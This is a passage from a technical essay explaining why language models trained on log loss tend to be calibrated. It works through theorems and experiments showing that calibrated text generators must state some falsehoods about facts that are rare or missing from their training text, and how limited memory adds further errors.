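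Błasiok and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability a model gives in case *x*, let *y* be the outcome, and let *κ* be any rule that replaces one probability with another. For a strictly proper loss ℓ, the model is perfectly calibrated exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

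If the outcomes to which a model gives 70% occur 70% of the time, replacing 70% with any other number raises the log loss, because log loss is proper. If they occur 60% of the time, replacing 70% with 60% lowers it. A model is called locally optimal if no relabelling of its outputs like this would lower its loss. Such a model is calibrated, though it may be far from the best possible model.

Perfect calibration is too much to expect of a neural network, and so is the ability to apply every possible relabelling, however jagged. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version that allows only smooth adjustments. If *E* is a smoothed measure of calibration error and *G* is the most that a smooth adjustment could reduce the squared-error loss (which is also proper), then

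$$E^2 \le G \le 2E$$

Similar bounds hold for log loss, with different constants and the adjustments made to log-odds. A model is therefore close to calibrated if and only if adjustment would improve its loss only slightly. For the model that predicts 0.9 when the frequency is 0.7, *E* is 0.2. Adjustment reduces its squared error from 0.25 to 0.21, so *G* is 0.04, which equals *E*².

Small errors add very little loss because the excess grows roughly with the square of the error. Predicting 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.7 adds an average of 0.22 bits per claim, but predicting 0.71 adds only about 0.0003. Log loss therefore strongly discourages large miscalibration but barely discourages errors of about one percentage point.

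### Whether language models are locally optimal

Nobody has proved that training makes large neural networks locally optimal. Błasiok and colleagues argue that this is plausible because a deep network can represent a smooth adjustment of its outputs with a few extra layers. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly larger network should achieve that reduction. They prove such a result for an idealised procedure that minimises squared error plus a penalty for complexity, provided that adjusting the outputs adds little complexity. They call the corresponding conjecture about gradient descent, the method developers use, informal and speculative.

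Calibration also requires local optimality on new data. Earlier image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and were often badly overconfident on new images. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text, often using each passage only once, so low training loss generally means low loss on new text too.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this condition by trying to improve the outputs of 45 public base models with between 7 million and 73 billion parameters. They fitted corrections on some recent web texts and applied them to others, using only the model's own probabilities as input. Even their flexible corrections reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. In the 23 Pythia and Qwen models, the probability given to the most likely token differed from how often that token actually came next by an average of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage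 points.

These tests can reveal miscalibration but can't rule it out, since a better correction might have lowered the loss more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could use more powerful corrections on small models they had trained themselves to predict one byte at a time. The corrections recovered less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss, so most of the rest probably came from information the models lacked rather than from miscalibration.

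The tests measure predictions that follow text written by people, but when a model writes a long passage, each prediction follows the model's own earlier output. If a model were fully calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions while writing would equal its loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reports that entropy per token rises and text quality falls as generated passages get longer. Among models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated this error about as fast as the smaller ones. Good calibration on human text therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration over long stretches of a model's own writing.

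### From tokens to meanings

Calibration over tokens is useful when one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In most other cases, we can't use it to judge how confident a model is in what it says. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These answers mean the same thing but begin with different tokens, so the probability of the first token partly reflects a choice of wording.

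Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead measure a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They ask the model the same question 50 times, sampling each answer from its probabilities, and group the answers by meaning. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's prediction is Paris and its semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, its prediction is correct 70% of the time.

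In symbols, let *B* be the rule that assigns an answer *z* to question *x* to a group. The model's probability for group *k* is the sum over all the ways of wording it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The definition works for any rule, so we could also group answers by length or language. The choice of *B* determines what kind of confidence we are testing.

The training objective isn't defined in terms of these groups. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless prove that, for any *B*, a model is calibrated over the groups if and only if it meets a version of the local optimality condition. The condition is that the model's loss can't be lowered by scaling the probability of every answer in its largest group by the same factor, chosen according to the model's confidence in that group. They also prove that being close to calibrated corresponds to being close to locally optimal.

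Suppose a model gives its most probable group of answers 70% probability on each of a set of questions, but that group is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the group by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the model's confidence to 60% and its log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. This adjustment is simple, so a model that has learned every easy way to reduce log loss should have learned it.

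### When a model can make the correction

This correction is hard to make because a language model can't directly change the probability of a whole answer. It writes one token at a time, so it has to start correcting with the first token, before it has written the answer.

To see what this requires, write *g*ᵢ for the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group, given the question and the first *i* tokens. For the example about France, *g*ᵢ is close to 1 once the model has written "Paris" and close to 0 once it has written "Rome". If the correction multiplies the probability of the largest group by *m*, the new probability of each token is proportional to

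$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \times \left[1 + (m-1)\,g_i\right]$$

With *m* = 0.64, the probability of the first token "Paris" is multiplied by 0.64 and that of "Rome" by 1. If 70% of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Paris, the probability of "The" is multiplied by 0.75. The model can therefore make the correction if it can calculate how likely each partial answer is to end in the largest group. It must also calculate its overall confidence from the question alone, because the size of the correction depends on that confidence.

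For both calculations, the model must be able to predict the spread of its own answers before it starts to write, but it doesn't need the right answer. A model that cannot identify a country's capital may still be able to predict that it would name one city 40% of the time and another 30%.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for semantic calibration is partly proved and partly conjectured. They proved that calibration over groups is equivalent to local optimality, and that a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities from the original ones, given the intermediate confidences *g*ᵢ. The correction is therefore easy to represent, but it may not be easy for a model to learn. For the remaining step, they assume that well-trained base models leave no easily learned improvement unused. A related theorem supports this assumption for networks that minimise the loss over a whole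 family of models, but nobody has proved it for the way developers train language models.

Three predictions follow from this explanation. Base models should be semantically calibrated on questions they can answer directly. There is no reason to expect models to stay calibrated after later training on a different objective. Calibration may also fail when a model reasons step by step, because it can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

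### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four question sets:

- GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics problems in words
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
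- SimpleQA, the short factual questions that Wei and colleagues chose to be hard for models.

Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, which set the style of the reply. The reply could be a word or phrase, or a full sentence. For the mathematics sets, a third style had the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). Simple text processing usually extracted the final answers in mathematics. A separate language model extracted most of the others and judged which of them meant the same thing.

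Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as we would expect if calibration depends on an answer's meaning rather than its wording.

Calibration also varied little with size, even down to models with fewer than a billion parameters. The more accurate models did not have lower calibration error either. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its semantic confidence is lower. Earlier studies found that calibration improves with size, but they measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

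A single reply does not show this kind of confidence. If a base model names Paris in 35 of 50 answers and Rome in 10, a person who asks once may receive "Rome" with no sign of doubt. If the model is semantically calibrated, the distribution of its answers contains information about its reliability, which someone can recover by asking repeatedly.

### Mistral, before and after post-training

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. These models differ from base models in several ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models with a common origin. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and still uses log loss. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers people or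 another model preferred. DPO's objective is not a proper scoring rule for the answers.

The DPO model was substantially miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised model were better calibrated. Learning to behave like an assistant therefore doesn't seem to be enough to destroy calibration. We would expect this result if calibration depends on continuing to train with a proper loss, but it comes from a single family of models, and the DPO model also had more training than the other two.

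In the first version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with an improper objective, but it doesn't imply that such training always destroys calibration.

### Reasoning before answering

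Chain of thought disrupted calibration even in base models. On mathematics problems, models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first.

Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, so the semantic confidence is 60%. If the same thing happens on every problem, the most common answer is always right, and the model's confidence is 40 percentage points too low. In the experiments on school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the attempts was often much lower than that accuracy. Post-trained models with chain of thought were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the competition problems.

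Nakkiran and colleagues then tested whether the ability to predict one's own answers explains the difference. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to predict the original model's distribution of final answers from a GSM8K question alone. For chain of thought, this meant predicting the final answers without generating the reasoning first. The training data were the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, so the test didn't require the correct answers.

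Combining the models with three styles of reply gave 15 cases. Where the adapter could closely match the spread of answers, the original model was well calibrated. The adapter's match was worst for the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model's full-sentence replies, and these cases also had high calibration error. This is the most direct evidence for the proposed condition, though it comes from one family of models and one set of questions.

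Together, the experiments give good support to the second premise for base models answering directly. The theorem about unavoidable falsehoods requires less, only a small gap *δ* between the total probabilities of certain sets of texts under the model and in its training text.

### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

So far the text has been accurate, but suppose a weather forecaster's log score depends on whether tomorrow's newspaper reports rain, not on whether it rains. She gets the best expected score by giving the probability that the newspaper will report rain. If the newspaper is reliable, her forecasts also predict the weather well. If it often reports rain on dry days, her forecasts will be wrong about the weather even though they are still calibrated to the newspaper's reports.

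A language model is in the same position as the forecaster. Suppose 80% of the documents about knuckle-cracking repeat the myth that it causes arthritis, and nothing in a question suggests one kind of document over the other. A model that matches the text then gives the myth a probability of 80%. This correctly predicts how often documents repeat the myth, but as an answer to the medical question it puts 80% confidence in a false claim.

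More training doesn't help, because the model already has the lowest possible loss on this choice. Asking the question 50 times doesn't help either, since about 40 of the answers will repeat the myth. Its semantic confidence will then be about 80%.

The difference between text and truth matters less for the question sets that Nakkiran and colleagues used. Most documents that name the author of a novel name the right one, so when a model is only 80% confident, it probably hasn't learned the fact well. Over many such questions, a calibrated model's 80% answers should be right about 80% of the time. The 80% for the knuckle myth is the same number, but it comes from disagreement between documents, and the answer is wrong every time.

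Nakkiran and colleagues recognise this limit. Their theory applies when the test questions and answers resemble the training text, and they treat ordinary trivia and mathematics as close enough. They would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, but they didn't test it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly states that training on log loss gives well-calibrated confidence when the data is representative of the true task.

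A model can also be well calibrated over a large set of questions while getting every question about a myth wrong. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets all 50 of the questions about myths wrong. If it gets 800 of the other 950 right, its accuracy is 80%, so its calibration error at that level of confidence is zero.

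## Why a calibrated text generator must state some falsehoods

The third premise is that a calibrated generator must sometimes state falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Myths such as the one about knuckles, by contrast, come from errors in that text.

Suppose a newspaper prints accurate obituaries, each with the person's birthday, and we want to compress the next one. If the earlier obituaries don't mention this person, they give no clue to the birthday, so the best code encodes it in log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits, whichever of the 365 dates it is. A language model that minimises log loss likewise gives each date a probability of 1/365. If we then use the model to write obituaries, it samples a birthday from those probabilities, and for an unfamiliar person the date is wrong 364 times in 365.

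The number of falsehoods therefore depends on how often the model writes about facts that its training text left out. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues extended it in a 2025 preprint to cover questions, as well as answers such as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

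### Estimating what the training text left out

The theorems rely on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, including 20 whose species appear only once on her list. She wants to know the chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't recorded. This chance is called the missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

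She can estimate the chance that her next sighting will be a new species by taking any bird off the list and treating it as that sighting. It would be new only if it was one of the 20 seen just once, so the chance is about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate.

For text, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data. If it is 20%, about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. The estimate works even if some facts are much more common than others. With a million independent examples, it has a 99% chance of being within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass, by a bound in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

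Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate, because it also brings in new rare facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection gets. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

### The 2024 theorem

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can work out her lunch from other people's lunches, but a model can learn to tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison.

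They assume nearly ideal conditions. Every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, and no prompt leads the model astray. They also assume that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no reason to favour one unseen statement over another. Then, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

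where *n* is the number of training documents. Miscalibration here compares the model's probabilities with the frequencies of statements in the source of the training text. It is zero if, for every probability *z*, the statements that the model produces with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in that source.

The third term is tiny for lunches, since false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones. Birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the term would subtract 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The 2024 theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about birthdays, the standard example, but the 2025 version fixes this.

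Kalai and Vempala also proved that the bound cannot be made much stronger. They described a model that memorises all the facts in its training text and produces random unseen statements at the singleton rate. This model is almost perfectly calibrated in their sense, and its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate.

### From writing text to judging it

The 2025 version rests on a more general idea, that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. We can use any language model to classify texts as valid or invalid by accepting those to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If a calibrated model makes many mistakes in this classification, it must also make many errors when it generates text.

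The theorem uses the following quantities:

- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but erroneous ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| members.
- *p* is the distribution that the training text comes from. It contains no errors, so *p*(*E*) = 0.
- *p̂* is the model's distribution, and err = *p̂*(*E*) is the probability that the model writes an error.
- *A* is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, which are those with *p̂*(*x*) > 1/|*E*|.
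- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test texts come from *p*, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random.
- *δ* = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)| is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts.

A small *δ* is the condition that we call generative calibration. It is weaker than Kalai and Vempala's condition because it compares total probabilities at only one threshold. For any model, and any training distribution without errors,

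$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 erroneous ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements its correct probability, 1/1,000. It has learned only the names of the other 200 people, so it divides each person's 1/1,000 evenly among the 365 dates, giving each date a probability of 1/365,000.

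The threshold is 1/364,000, so the classifier accepts the 800 true statements that the model has learned and rejects every statement about the other 200 people, including their real birthdays. It misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test and none of the false half, so err_iiv is 10%. Both the model and the training distribution give the accepted statements a total probability of 80%, so *δ* is zero. According to the theorem, at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, of the model's statements must be false. The actual figure is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

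The proof deals separately with the classifier's two types of mistake. If the classifier accepts an erroneous text, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model sometimes generates it. If the classifier rejects valid texts, generative calibration requires the model to give all the rejected texts together about as much probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The remaining probability must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each type of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

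### Why log loss keeps *δ* small

The model in the example could avoid falsehoods by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned. Its error rate would be zero and *δ* would be 0.2, so the theorem would not guarantee any errors. But a fifth of new statements from the source are about the other 200 people, and the model's log loss on those statements would be infinite.

A less extreme change also increases log loss. Suppose the model gives the 200 people a total probability of 1% instead of 20%. Its error rate falls from 19.9% to 1.0%, but each statement about these people takes 4.3 more bits to encode. Statements about the other 800 take slightly fewer bits, but the average still rises by 0.62 bits per statement. Log loss therefore penalizes the model for avoiding subjects on which it lacks the facts.

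Kalai and colleagues express this as a derivative. Multiply the model's probability for every accepted text by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. If *L* is the log loss in natural logarithms, then apart from a constant,

$$L(s) = -p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), which equals *δ* up to sign. For the model that gives the 200 people only 1%, the slope is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, so reducing *s* lowers the loss. Whenever *δ* is above zero, some small change in *s* would lower the loss. By Błasiok and colleagues' local optimality argument, a model flexible enough to make that change should therefore finish training with a small *δ*.

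As with other calibration errors, log loss barely penalises a small gap. In the example, a *δ* of 0.01 adds only about 0.0005 bits per statement. But it lowers the guaranteed error rate by only one percentage point, so small departures from calibration don't let the model avoid stating falsehoods.

The theorem covers any method of fitting a distribution to text, not only next-token prediction, so it applies to any good compressor used as a generator.

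### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the classifier can do no better than chance on an unfamiliar question. Training gives no information about the answer, so we can treat the person's birthday as if it were chosen at random after training. Whichever of the 365 dates the classifier accepts, its expected error rate on that person is one half. Doubling err_iiv then gives roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

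This leads to a bound in terms of the training data. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question *c*. A singleton is now a question that appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is only 0.5 percentage points.

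The table shows what the bound guarantees when the singleton rate is 20% and *δ* is zero. The last column shows an error rate that some calibrated model can stay at or below, also with 99% probability. That model memorises the answers in its training data and guesses at random on other questions.

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum errors | Achievable by a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
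| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues simplify the result to say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a good approximation for very large datasets, but for a million examples, the term with √*N* subtracts 11.8 percentage points and makes the guarantee much weaker. The term only allows for chance variation and looseness in the proof, so smaller datasets don't necessarily lead to fewer errors. It matters when we apply the theorem to a narrow subject, because *N* then counts only the examples on that subject.

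### Falsehoods about facts that appear often

Training text repeats facts like the capital of France many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero and the bound doesn't require any errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors advertise their work, so most references should appear several times, yet invented references have been one of the best-known types of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible.

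The reduction to classification also covers errors that come from a poor model. The bound still holds when opt(*G*), the lowest error rate that any classifier built from a given type of model can reach, replaces err_iiv. No amount of training data will remove the resulting errors.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" after the words "out of". Because those two words are all it can use, it must predict the next word identically in both. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, even after seeing each sentence a million times.

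### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

If the theory is right, hallucination should increase with the singleton rate and decrease with some kinds of miscalibration. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested both predictions in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item in a list based on the one before it. The lists contained facts about films: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated, and hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Hallucination rose only half as fast as the singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

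They then kept the singleton rate fixed and counted some training examples twice. Repeating 312 of 5,000 examples, about 6%, clearly raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. When they repeated nearly all the examples, miscalibration returned to its original level, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. One, T5-small, was trained on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. Late in training, they began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times, and hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy in recalling specific facts stayed roughly the same, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

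The timing had the opposite effect in two GPT-2 models, which hallucinated more after late repetition and 8–10% less after repetition at the start of training. Miscalibration therefore doesn't reduce falsehoods by itself. In the example with 1,000 people, the model could pick one date for each unfamiliar person and always state that date. This would raise *δ* to about 0.2 but leave the expected error rate at 19.9%. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by moving probability from uncertain statements to facts the model has learned well.

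In a more recent experiment with real scientific data, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*). They counted a training example as a singleton if no other example used the same combination of elements, and built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%.

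One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, was tested on materials from the same database that it hadn't seen. As the singleton rate rose, it proposed more formulas that were absent from its training data, both correct and incorrect. Going through the training data three or five times raised the calibration error most where there were many singletons. After these repeated passes, a higher singleton rate no longer led to more correct proposals on later materials.

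These experiments support the link between singletons and new statements, true or false. However, both teams themselves set the singleton rate of a fine-tuning dataset. To predict how often a base model should hallucinate about birthdays, someone would have to count the singletons in the web text it was trained on.

### When unseen facts are partly predictable

Uzunoglu and colleagues dispute the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If it were correct, a model would have almost no chance of stating a truth that was missing from its training text. But regularities in chemistry make some untested formulas much more promising than others, and the team's models found correct ones.

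They therefore separate a "frontier" of promising candidates from the remaining unseen statements. If the frontier statements a model produces are true with average probability *γ*, it should produce *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for every falsehood among them. That is one discovery per falsehood when *γ* is 50%, and nine when it is 90%. The theorem for arbitrary facts covers the opposite extreme, where knowing some people's birthdays doesn't help predict anyone else's.

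A model can probably work out most facts in part from other information. For example, a person's first name gives a rough idea of when they were born, and their graduation date gives a better one. The singleton rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model gets such facts wrong.

### Why "I don't know" in the training text isn't enough

A model doesn't have to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, and they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

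A base model can still hallucinate even if its training text contains many examples of people declining to answer. Suppose people answer 90% of birthday questions and say "I don't know" to the other 10%. A model that matches the text will also decline 10% of the time. Those people declined because of gaps in their own knowledge, which are unrelated to the gaps in the model's. The model will therefore sometimes decline to give a birthday it has memorised, and it will guess 90% of the time when it hasn't learned the date.

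A calibrated model could avoid errors by outputting "I don't know" only if that phrase appeared in its training text exactly where the model lacks the answer. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition because its writers can't tell what a future model will have memorised. Developers could write such examples after testing a particular model, but they would then be training it to match a different distribution.

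### Why a perfect predictor wouldn't err

A model that matched the training distribution exactly would have a *δ* of zero and would never state a falsehood, because the distribution contains none. This is consistent with the theorem, because err_iiv would also be zero. In the example with 1,000 people, the perfect model's classifier would accept all the true birthdays and reject all the false ones. But such a model would need to encode the 200 birthdays missing from its training sample.

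The model therefore states falsehoods because it lacks knowledge and because it is under pressure to write about the subject anyway. Log loss is responsible only for the pressure, and it also rewards the model for learning more. If the model learns another 100 of the birthdays, its loss falls by 0.85 bits per statement and its error rate falls from 19.9% to 10.0%, so better compression comes with fewer falsehoods. The two conflict only when a model could avoid errors by writing less often about unfamiliar people, as when it gives them 1% of its probability instead of 20%.

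### A bound that doesn't need calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether the result needs calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that don't appear in its training text. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

If there are at most *K* facts and |*U*| unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance of being true. Das and Srivastava then prove that, with probability at least 1 − *η*,

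$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

Suppose there are 10,000 unseen statements for every fact, and a model gives unseen statements a total probability of 20%. If we set *η* to 0.01, we can be 99% sure that at least 19.8% of its output is false. This holds whether the model spreads the 20% evenly over the unseen statements or puts it on a few, and whether or not the model is calibrated.

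A model states falsehoods because it makes new claims about things it can't work out. Calibration matters because it forces the model to make such claims when the training text is incomplete. A model trained with another objective would also state falsehoods if it made as many new claims, so giving up calibration would help only if the model then made fewer.

The proof still depends on the assumption that Uzunoglu and colleagues dispute. It also treats both an invented birthday and a correct sum missing from the training text as unseen statements that are almost certainly false.

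Das and Srivastava's experiments leave open how well the result applies to modern models. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be plausible reviews closely followed the innovation rate. But a text can pass as a review even if everything in it is false, so the test measured plausibility more than truth.

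### Matching the text and having calibrated confidence

Unlike calibrated confidence, generative calibration requires a model to produce statements about as often as they occur in the training text.

Suppose a model is asked about many birthdays. It has learned 80% of them and always answers those correctly. The training text always gives a date and never says "I don't know". The table compares four ways of replying to the other 20%, the last of which counts as an abstention.

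| Reply when the birthday is unfamiliar | Errors over all questions | *δ* | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, stated as fact | 19.9% | 0 | Calibrated across repeated answers, but the wording shows no doubt |
| The same date every time, with "definitely" | 19.9% | 0.2 | Far too high |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.2 | None stated |
| "I could name a date, but I'd have one chance in 365" | 0% | 0.2 | Calibrated |

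Only the random dates satisfy generative calibration. As in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the model's uncertainty shows only when we ask repeatedly and get dates spread over the whole year. The same model can state a falsehood and still have calibrated probabilities.

The speaker who gives the odds has calibrated confidence and states nothing false. He fails generative calibration because he gives odds where the training text gives dates. His *δ* equals that of the bluffer who says "definitely", so a large *δ* can result from either careful abstention or extreme overconfidence.

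In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This is correct if "calibrated" refers to *δ* and the model faces many questions it can't answer. With a missing mass of 20%, a model that makes no errors must have a *δ* of about 0.2. On questions about country capitals, a model could make no errors and still have a *δ* of zero.

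The statement is misleading if readers take it to be about confidence. A model can decline to guess and give accurate odds without contradicting the theorem. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for scoring models depends on a similar ability, since they want models to abstain when their chance of being right is below a stated threshold. A model can do this reliably only if it estimates that chance well.

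They also separate the two ideas when they discuss Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that reports calibration error. They point out that a model would have no calibration error if it always answered wrongly with 0% confidence, and the largest possible calibration error if it always answered correctly with 0% confidence. Developers can remove the falsehoods that the theorem describes without making a model's confidence less accurate, but they have to make the model depart from its training text, which raises its log loss.

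## What limited memory adds to the argument

The fourth premise is that limited memory makes a model confident in some falsehoods. The theorems about calibrated generators concern facts that the training text omits or states only once. But a model can also get a birthday wrong after reading it many times, because a finite number of parameters can't hold everything in the text. Here "compression" refers to this limit on memory, not to the training loss.

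### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes, then trained models from scratch on biographies of these people with ordinary next-token loss. Because the attributes were random, the researchers could calculate the minimum information a model must have stored to predict them as well as it did.

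Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and designs. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not change this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-style models that memorised random data.

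At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. A birthday takes 8.5 bits, so the same capacity would hold about 1.6 billion birthdays.

In practice, much less capacity is available for any one type of fact. The same parameters also hold grammar, reasoning and everything else the model learns, and facts it sees less often are stored less efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter when they saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

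### Checking facts with too little memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask what errors a system should make if it can't store all the facts it has seen. They assume that every true fact appears in training, so unseen facts can't cause errors. They also assume that the facts follow no pattern, so the system can't work out the ones it hasn't stored. Given a claim, the system must decide whether it is on the list of facts, which computer scientists call a membership test.

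The simplest example is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom published in 1970. It starts as a row of bits set to 0. To store a fact, we run it through several scrambling functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and set the bits at those positions to 1. To check a claim, we use the same functions to find its positions and accept it if they all contain 1. This check always accepts stored facts and usually rejects false claims. But sometimes other facts happen to have set all of a false claim's positions to 1, and then the filter gives the same result as for a stored fact.

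To use as little memory as possible, we could pick such a filter from a long numbered list of random filters, each of which accepts a fraction *ε* of all possible claims. The chance that a given filter accepts all *n* facts is *ε*ⁿ, so we would have to try about 1/*ε*ⁿ filters to find one that does. We then need to store only its number, which takes *n* log₂(1/*ε*) bits, or log₂(1/*ε*) bits per fact. When facts are very rare among the possible claims, no filter that accepts every fact and only a fraction *ε* of all claims can use less.

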